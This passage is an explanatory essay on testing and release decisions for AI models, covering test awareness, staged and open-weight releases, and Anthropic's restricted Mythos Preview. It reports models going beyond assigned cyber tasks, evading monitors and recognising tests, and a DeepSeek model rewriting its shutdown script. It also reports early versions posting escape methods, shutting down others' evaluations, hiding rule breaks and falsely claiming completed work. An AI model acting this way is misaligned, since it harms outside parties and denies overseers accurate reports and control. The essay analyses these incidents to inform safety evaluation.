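| 0% | 40% | × 2.00 | 4 |
| 43% | 57% | × 1.40 | 7 |
| 96% | 78% | × 1.02 | 109 |

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

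They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model thought the setting was simulated. The likelihood ratio supports this. An unsafe model that recognizes a test can pass as easily as a safe one, so a pass is only weak evidence of safety. But a safe model would almost never attack a real developer, so an attack is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, whatever it thought was happening.

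Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this setting, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognizing tests. The good results deserve nearly their full weight if the cause is training but much less if it is recognition, and evaluators cannot tell which it is from the scores alone.

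### When the subject can shape its own results

In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) model a test subject that can deliberately change its results. An employer has a worker on probation, and the worker knows whether he is good or bad. The employer can hire him, fire him, or continue testing at a cost. A good worker always works hard, while a bad one can slack off or imitate a good one at a cost. Only hard work can produce a pass, which leads to hiring, and only slacking can produce a fail, which leads to firing.

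If the bad worker imitates the good one, both produce the same results and the employer learns nothing. The employer can therefore learn only from tests that are too weak to be worth faking. Suppose passes and fails arrive at the same monthly rate, λ, and being hired rather than fired is worth D to the worker. By imitating, a bad worker swaps the risk of a fail for the same chance of a pass, a gain of λ × D a month. He will not bother as long as

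λ × D ≤ monthly cost of imitation.

The more the worker has to gain, or the cheaper imitation is, the less the employer can learn each month.

With the payoffs from the opening section, hiring a good worker is worth 1, hiring a bad one costs 9, and the cutoff for hiring is a 90% chance that the worker is good. At the cutoff, testing brings the employer 0.9 × λ a month, because a good worker passes at rate λ and hiring him is then worth 1. If testing costs 0.1 a month, λ must be at least 0.11 for testing to be worthwhile. If D is 2, a test passed at that rate is worth faking unless imitation costs at least 0.22 a month. If imitation costs less, the employer should skip testing, hire at once above 90%, fire at once below it, and accept the mistakes.

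When imitating a good worker is harder, testing is worthwhile if the employer is unsure enough about the worker. Only good workers pass and only bad ones fail, though both may wait a long time. If testing also takes few resources, the employer looks only for failures when the worker seems doubtful and only for passes when he seems promising. A bad worker who is close to being fired has little left to lose from a fail, so the employer can search hard for failures without giving him a reason to fake. An employer who could commit to a plan in advance would instead keep the same test throughout, even when nearly sure whether the worker is good.

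An unsafe AI model that imitates a safe one gives up whatever it could have gained by misbehaving during tests. If it can tell tests from ordinary use, it gives up very little, and testing is then least useful. It gives up more when tests look like ordinary use, because it would have to behave well nearly all the time. The comparison with the worker is limited because the worker fakes results in order to be hired, whereas a model might behave better in tests only because its training rewarded good behavior in similar settings. In that case, more realistic tests would still help, but weaker ones would not.

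### Tests that every strong model passes, and tests that share a flaw

A test can lose its value even if no model recognizes the test. If safe models pass 98% of the time and unsafe ones 96%, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1.02. Scores near 0% or 100% are also the quickest to measure precisely, so optstop tends to finish soonest on tests that nearly every model passes.

Tests of dangerous capabilities reassure testers when a model fails them. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 5.5 relied partly on such failures. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's results on chemical and biological weapons differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, which may simply mean that the two models are alike. Anthropic judged that neither model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, partly because Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had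 counted against Mythos 5.1. Once models stop failing such tests, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, and testers need harder ones.

Adding more tests of the same kind helps less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a whole set of tests shares a flaw, such as an obviously artificial setting, that lets an unsafe model pass as often as a safe one. Without the flaw, four passes would multiply the odds of safety by 2⁴ = 16. With the possible flaw, a safe model passes all four 41% of the time, and an unsafe one does so

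0.7 × 0.4⁴ + 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 14%

of the time. The odds rise by a factor of only 2.9. A longer run of passes can never raise them by more than

1 ÷ chance of the shared flaw = 1/0.3 = 3.3.

A tester who starts from even odds therefore stays below 77%, however many passes the model collects.

Neither of optstop's conditions would reveal this problem. A flaw that affects every question equally leaves the results exchangeable, and shuffling the questions does not remove it, so the interval would keep narrowing around a misleading score.

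### How independent the other evidence is

The best reply to these doubts is that developers use several kinds of test. They can also run uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model, invite outside testers, and examine the model's internals. If a second source of evidence also has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the two flaws are unrelated, both sources fail 9% of the time. The limit on the odds then rises from 3.3 to 11, and the belief can reach 92%. The gain is smaller if the flaws are related. If both sources fail 20% of the time, the limit is 5, and the belief cannot pass 83%.

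An uplift trial measures what people achieve with and without the model, which is closer to the actual harm than a benchmark score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly defines one of its danger levels as the ability to give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. But these trials are slow and usually small. If 10 of 20 people succeed with the model and 6 of 20 succeed without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 15 points. The task must also stand in for a real attack, and the model may still recognize it as a test.

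Outside testers bring different methods and have less reason to want a release, but they may depend on the developer for their information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and background trends. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Anthropic then cited METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. The agreement adds some support, but treating METR's findings as fully independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

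METR (2026) made its observations of Mythos 5.2 by September 23, on a version it calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on November 9. METR's tests therefore did not cover any changes made in the seven weeks between those dates.

Outside testing can still reveal what a developer missed. AISI published its report on the Mythos 5 incident on August 4, 2026. In the system card for its next Mythos model, released on September 1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

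Analysis of a model's internals does not depend on what the model writes, which matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also recognize a test without leaving any trace in its text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

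Readings of a model's internals can share a flaw too. Another AI model judged the readings for Mythos 5.2, and it could have made the same mistake in every transcript. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. Testers could measure its effect directly by comparing behavior in the same scenarios with and without signs of a test. If the behavior didn't change, a pass would again count as full evidence, even if the model knew it was being tested.

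## Open weights: releases that cannot be undone

In stopping models, approval is final. Among AI releases, publishing an AI model's weights fits this assumption best. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its answers. Once they are published, users can run the model without the developer's safeguards and train it further. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

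### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It published the smallest of four versions and held back the rest because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the fears. OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time. The last column of the table gives the average credibility score people gave each version's writing in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

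| Parameters (number of weights) | Released in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 5 | 6.91 |

In August, OpenAI expected to publish the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Four research institutions were studying the unreleased model. Cornell looked at disinformation, the Middlebury Institute at use by extremists, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at whether software could recognize the model's writing.

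People found text from the largest version of GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it. But Middlebury showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognized the largest version's text about 95% of the time, although in August the company had said that a usable detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. If 1% of posts on a website came from GPT-2, and the detector misjudged 5% of both human and GPT-2 posts, only 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written, compared with 91% at 99.9% accuracy.

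OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 anyway. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had published larger models since August, and OpenAI also wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. It had said publicly that bad findings might change its plan, but not how bad they would have to be, a threshold that the organizers of a clinical trial set before the first patient enrolls.

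Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract attention. Others doubted that withholding the model would achieve much. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. A student in Munich who had replicated the model decided not to publish the copy after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that others could replicate the model too.

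### What a small step can teach

OpenAI used what it learned from each version to decide about the next. A small irreversible step like this can be worthwhile for what it teaches, even if its expected payoff is negative. In the opening section's example, releasing a safe model is worth 1 and releasing an unsafe one is worth −9, so the cutoff is 90%. A developer who is 80% sure that the full model is safe should not release it, because the expected payoff is −1.

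Suppose a small version carries a tenth of the stakes, so that publishing it brings 0.1 if the full model is safe and costs 0.9 if it is not. On average this step loses 0.1. But if the full model is unsafe, there is a 70% chance that people will visibly misuse the small one first. If no misuse appears, the developer's belief that the full model is safe rises to 93%, and it publishes the full model. The whole plan is worth

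0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 9 − 0.1 = 0.16,

which is better than publishing nothing. If the chance of seeing misuse falls below about 61%, the plan is no longer worth its cost.

That chance may be low, because a small model can be too weak to be worth misusing, and the lack of misuse is then little evidence about a larger one. OpenAI also looked for misuse mainly on public websites and forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring can detect amateurs but may miss skilled criminals and governments. The most direct evidence about the largest GPT-2 came from partners who had private access to it.

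Each small step also makes the next one harder to refuse. After OpenAI described GPT-2 and published smaller versions, it concluded that keeping the full model secret would not stop a motivated group from building it. The developer may also lose control of the schedule. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

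*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers who depend on the developer for early access may hesitate to report unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets that access, which would also bring in a wider range of uses.

### Why irreversible choices reward delay

Economists first studied irreversible decisions like this in environmental problems. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore, when society would learn more about its value over time. Leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. A comparison of today's expected costs and benefits omits the value of that flexibility, so it favors development too much, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average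 will choose the irreversible action too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies this reasoning to companies. A chance to invest resembles a financial option, and a company that invests gives up the option to wait. The book includes what Ben Bernanke named the "bad news principle" in 1983, which is that only possible bad news makes waiting valuable.

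The principle is easy to derive for open weights. Suppose that publishing now brings a benefit of b in the first year. At the end of that year, the developer learns whether the world can cope with the model. If it can, which has probability q, the weights are worth G from then on. If it cannot, weights that are already public do harm of L. Then

value of publishing now = b + qG − (1 − q)L,

value of waiting a year = qG.

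Publishing now is better only if b exceeds (1 − q)L. The future benefit G doesn't affect the choice because the developer can still obtain it after waiting. If b is 0.3, q is 90% and L is 9, waiting is better by 0.6, whether G is 5 or 500. A model's great promise therefore favors publishing now only to the extent that a year's delay would lose some of it.

This calculation assumes that the developer will learn the answer without publishing the weights. But sometimes people discover a model's uses and dangers only by using it. The best response is then a smaller or more restricted release, because just waiting would provide no new information.

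### Cheap patches and costly pivots

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) uses the theory of options to explain why AI companies alternate between quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional major changes. In the model, a company privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which moves partly at random. The company can make a cheap and easily reversible "patch", such as a price change or extra training, or a costly "pivot", such as a new base model. It patches when the state falls to a lower limit, pivots when the state rises to an upper limit, and does neither in between.

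The company also chooses how often to publish information about performance and safety. Buhai predicts that these publications will become rarer and vary less just before a major release, then jump at the release. Published performance should settle at different levels after patches and after pivots. Debt should hardly affect when companies patch, but it may distort when they pivot.

Buhai explains how to test these predictions using release notes and published evaluations, but does not test them. The theory is also about a different kind of irreversibility from the one that worried OpenAI in 2019. A pivot is hard to reverse because switching back costs the company, or whoever takes it over, a lot of money. The theory leaves out harm to outsiders, so it may help predict when a company will make a large change, but it does not predict how much safety testing the company will do first.

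### gpt-oss: testing the worst case

After GPT-2, OpenAI published no open-weight language model for more than five years. It planned to release one in early summer 2025, but in June chief executive Sam Altman postponed it, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On July 11, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He gave no new date and said that once the weights were out, OpenAI could not pull them back. The company released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5.

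Because users can retrain an open model, testing only the version that the developer intends to publish would miss much of the danger. OpenAI therefore trained private copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and tested those. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copies performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the retrained copies did not reach that level.

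OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b or better, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models, and said their results contributed to the decision to go ahead.

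This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. In 2019 it had watched what people did with weaker versions, while in 2025 its own staff tried to make the actual model dangerous. Few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's skill at training models, so the staff's failure to reach the High level was informative. The result will become less informative as training methods improve, because the published weights will remain available. The tests also covered only two kinds of harm.

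OpenAI's two questions can have different answers in the long run. Suppose developers allow each new open model to be 5% better at some dangerous task than the best one already available. Each release adds little, but after 20 releases the capability has grown by a factor of 2.7. Comparing new models only with existing ones would never stop this growth, whereas a fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level eventually would.

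### Open-weight decisions in 2026

In July 2026, Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible and describes the company's tests. Its staff ran their own evaluations and a worst-case training study. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. As with gpt-oss, much of the case for release rested on the model being behind the frontier.

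For more powerful models, Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages. A small group would use a hosted version first, followed by the public under monitoring. Users could also retrain the model on the company's servers before the company published the weights. This improves on the GPT-2 approach because people use the same model at every stage and the company can withdraw it at any stage but the last. However, safeguards on the hosted version may prevent the misuse that the company needs to learn about, and someone planning an attack can wait for the weights. The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, but it plans to publish these conditions later.

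The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further on December 3, 2026, with a policy that sets conditions for some weight releases. The company compares each model with existing ones separately for the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The table is based on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

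| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

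DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, and it tests every model it may publish without the safeguards of its hosted service. Concordia AI, a safety organization, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with those safeguards and in 40% without them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to release the weights. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

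Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a model can move down without becoming safer. An L3 model becomes L2 when closed models improve, and L1 when someone publishes a better open model. The top two tiers also require an analysis against fixed "red lines", which could prevent the gradual growth described above. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee includes people from the model and product teams, so it lacks the independence of a clinical trial's monitoring board.

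The policy's status is also unclear. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 观察者网, says the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website on December 4. It also says that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of publishing weights. Such a reduction would lower L, the harm in the bad case, and so make waiting less valuable. Researchers don't yet know whether the reduction would last, since a model that reasons well may be able to work out what its developer tried to remove.

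### The case for publishing early

Supporters of open weights argue that delay has drawbacks the developer may overlook. Outside researchers can examine a published model directly instead of relying on the developer's account. Thinking Machines points out that researchers needed open weights to learn how easily people can defeat a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A neutral board could grant some of this access without a public release, but it would have to decide in advance who might find something useful. If outsiders find a flaw in a published model, though, the developer cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

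Open weights also help defenders build tools. The winning team in a US government competition on AI and cybersecurity retrained a model to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI built models that check content for safety from the gpt-oss weights. Defenders can run such tools on their own computers without sending private data to a developer. In 2019, "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2 that wrote fake news, and argued that publishing large text generators would help people detect their output. The largest GROVER model recognized text from the GROVER models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this argument. A model of a type not designed to generate text, and smaller than the largest GPT-2, made a better detector than a version of GPT-2 its own size. Defenders therefore did not necessarily need the generator, though samples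 of its writing were useful for training the detector.

The last argument is that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model anyway. The UK's AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports. Withholding a frontier model's weights may then prevent only a few months of harm. But it also sacrifices only a few months of benefit. Suppose each month of public access is worth 1 if the model is safe and costs 9 if it is not, and a rival will publish an equivalent in T months. With belief p that the model is safe, publishing now is worth

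T × (10p − 9).

The cutoff stays at 90% no matter how soon the rival will publish. A developer that thinks its model is probably too dangerous cannot justify publishing it by pointing to the rival.

The rival does reduce the value of waiting for more evidence. If the developer is 95% confident that the model is safe, publishing now is worth 0.5 × T, where T is the number of months until the rival's release. If one more month of testing would settle whether the model is safe, waiting is worth 0.95 × (T − 1). With six months until the rival's release, waiting is better, at 4.75 compared with 3. With two months, it is slightly worse, at 0.95 compared with 1. This assumes that the rival will publish regardless of what the developer does. If the rival's decision depends on the developer's, publishing early may lead the rival to publish sooner too.

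## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given first to defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Unlike OpenAI, which had first given everyone a weaker version of GPT-2, Anthropic gave a few organizations the full model and kept it hosted so that it could still cut off access.

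### One day of review before internal use

Anthropic's staff got the model first. They normally start using a new model once it does well enough on tests during training. Mythos Preview had improved so much that the company worried it might damage Anthropic's internal systems. The system card describes a new step, a 24-hour review in which only a small group could use the model as an agent, with tools and access to other software.

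Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, and the team replayed a week of real coding requests with the model. Security experts tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. However, the model was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps. Research leaders approved wider internal use, which began on February 24.

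The worst behavior appeared only after that. In one test, an early version broke out of a secured computer, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher told an early version to end one evaluation, it also shut down similar evaluations that other staff were running. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. It acknowledged that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first gave them to staff.

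In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, an early version of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. A one-day review was unlikely to catch behavior this rare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 interactions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 interactions. Anthropic also points out that limiting a model to a small group of testers reduces the damage it can do, but can't match the variety of situations in real use.

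Anthropic changed the training several times in response to these incidents, so the model its partners received differed slightly from the one that had gone through the review.

### What the cyber tests showed

Anthropic restricted the model largely because of its results in computer security. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten attempts, so the test was too easy to measure further progress. In CyberGym, a harder test, the model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a short description.

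In a third test, Mythos Preview had to turn crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser into exploits that run an attacker's code. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the crashes, and the test left out some of the browser's defenses. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts. Almost all the successes used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those flaws from the test.

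The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its main test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model had completed the attack before, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced, out of 1,507 | 67% | 83% |
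| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| AISI simulation: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI simulation: full attacks completed, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

The version Anthropic gave its partners was even stronger. It completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

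Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and finds the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can write exploits. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 level, but some of that rise may be due to the free use, worth up to $100 million, that Anthropic had offered partners. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

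Skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restriction, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), but partners mostly need help finding and fixing flaws. If older models could already find many of the same flaws, early access helped partners less than the number of discoveries suggests. It still helped, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

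### A choice the scaling policy did not require

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had revised in February. The system card covers four such risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low overall. It rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

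Misuse in cyberattacks is not one of the four, and according to a footnote in the card, the policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic based its decision on a standard it had not written down in advance, so someone who had only the policy and the risk ratings would probably have expected a general release.

Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of the tests with objective answers, and Anthropic wrote that it increasingly relied on subjective judgments for its ratings instead. For example, it concluded that the model could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, mainly because staff had used it every day and did not think it could replace senior researchers. Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic calculated would less than double the pace of research.

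Experienced users may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But nobody knows how often they would call a dangerous model safe, so their opinions have no known likelihood ratio. These users also work for the company that profits from release.

### From 50 partners to 200

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the partner program. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block risky requests, because blocking would have hindered legitimate defensive work. It relied on choosing users carefully in place of some of the safeguards that a general release would need.

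In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the plan would have added about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120 organizations, and that officials were concerned about security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. A shortage of computing capacity would be a different reason for restricting access from the one Anthropic gave. The company replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

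On June 2, after weeks of discussions with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of the new partners supply power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic could have added computers since April, so the expansion does not show whether capacity was a problem then.

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, although it later released a model of similar capability, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Later Mythos models also went only to vetted organizations at first, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals.

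### Waiting to change the state

By April, another test of Mythos Preview's hacking skills was very unlikely to change Anthropic's decision, because the model had already written working exploits and failing a later test would not have made it less dangerous.

Anthropic was also waiting for safeguards that could stop attackers from misusing the model without hindering defenders, and for the owners of important software to fix its flaws. In a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had yet developed strong enough safeguards. Partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks, but fixing them was much slower. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%), and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon,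 because most of the usual 90-day period for fixes still remained.

In Wald's problem, the state is fixed, so waiting without testing achieves nothing, and tests leave the tester's belief unchanged on average. Safeguards and repairs change the state, so they can predictably raise the chance that release is safe.

Suppose release is certainly unsafe today, and each month of work has a 20% chance of making it safe. After t months, the chance that release is safe is

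1 − 0.8ᵗ.

This passes the running example's 90% cutoff after 11 months without any testing. Testing then has a new purpose, which is to find out whether the work has succeeded. A developer that could check this each month would wait only five months on average. Similarly, Anthropic planned to use its safeguards first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model and improve them there.

Repairs and safeguards can also reduce the harm from an unsafe release, which lowers the cutoff. If they reduce that harm from 9 to 3 in the running example, the cutoff falls from 90% to 75%. A developer that is 80% sure the model is safe should then release it, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the model.

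Software engineers have long studied when to stop testing a product that testing itself improves. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes a model by Goel and Okumoto in which fixing a fault costs c₁ before release and a larger amount, c₂, afterwards. Each week of testing costs c₃. The total cost is

c₁ × faults found before release + c₂ × faults found after release + c₃ × weeks of testing.

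One more week of testing saves c₂ − c₁ for each fault it finds. The company should therefore release the product when

faults found per week = c₃ ÷ (c₂ − c₁).

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, and each week of testing finds 10% of those that remain. If finding a fault early saves 5 and a week of testing costs 10, the company should stop when a week of testing finds only two faults. That happens after about 16 weeks, with 20 faults left. This rule compares the benefit of another week of testing with its cost, and doesn't depend on a belief about a fixed state.

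In practice, testing both improves software and shows how good it is. Dalal and Mallows combined these two roles in 1988, and *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains their work. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), they weigh the cost of testing, including lost business, against the cost of releasing software with an unknown number of faults. In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (1994), Dalal and McIntosh also let the program change during testing, and they say the usual assumption that it stays the same is generally unwarranted.

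These models describe the wait for safe software better than Wald's does, but they need correcting because Goel and Okumoto treat a fault as fixed once testing finds it. In Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview could find flaws much faster than people could fix them, so the number fixed per week should determine how long to wait.

### A separate cutoff for partners

A model with a fixed state can still explain why a developer might give partners access first. Suppose that partner access is worth 0.2 if the model is safe and costs 0.3 if it is not. The gain is smaller than from general release because fewer people benefit, and the loss is smaller because fewer people can misuse the model. With belief p that the model is safe, partner access is worth

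0.2p − 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.3.

This is zero at p = 0.6, so the cutoff for release to partners is 60%, compared with 90% for release to everyone. The table starts from even odds, and each passed test doubles the odds that the model is safe, as in the opening section.

| Straight passes | Belief | Value of partner access | Value of general release | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.05 | −4.00 | neither |
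| 1 | 67% | 0.03 | −2.33 | partners |
| 2 | 80% | 0.10 | −1.00 | partners |
| 3 | 89% | 0.14 | −0.11 | partners |
| 4 | 94% | 0.17 | 0.41 | everyone |

One pass is enough to give partners access, while general release still needs four. The partner program also slightly raises the standard for general release. The developer now compares general release with partner access instead of with no release, so it needs to be about 92% sure.

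The table covers only the value of acting immediately. A developer may want to keep testing beyond four passes before general release, because it is final. That reason for delay is weaker for partner access, which the developer can withdraw. If the model passed the first round and failed the second, the belief would fall to 40% and the developer could end the program, but could not undo any harm already done.

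This calculation applies to a developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous, but Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview could be dangerous in the wrong hands. If "safe" means safe for everyone to use, p was close to zero, and the formula would rule out giving partners access too.

Partner access made sense because each stage of release depends on a different question, and so needs its own belief as well as its own cutoff. General release depended on whether attackers could misuse the model, while Anthropic's decision about partners depended on whether they would keep it secure and whether it would behave well on their systems. The internal incidents were evidence about its behavior, and Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that was hard to reverse.

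### A race between patches and exploits

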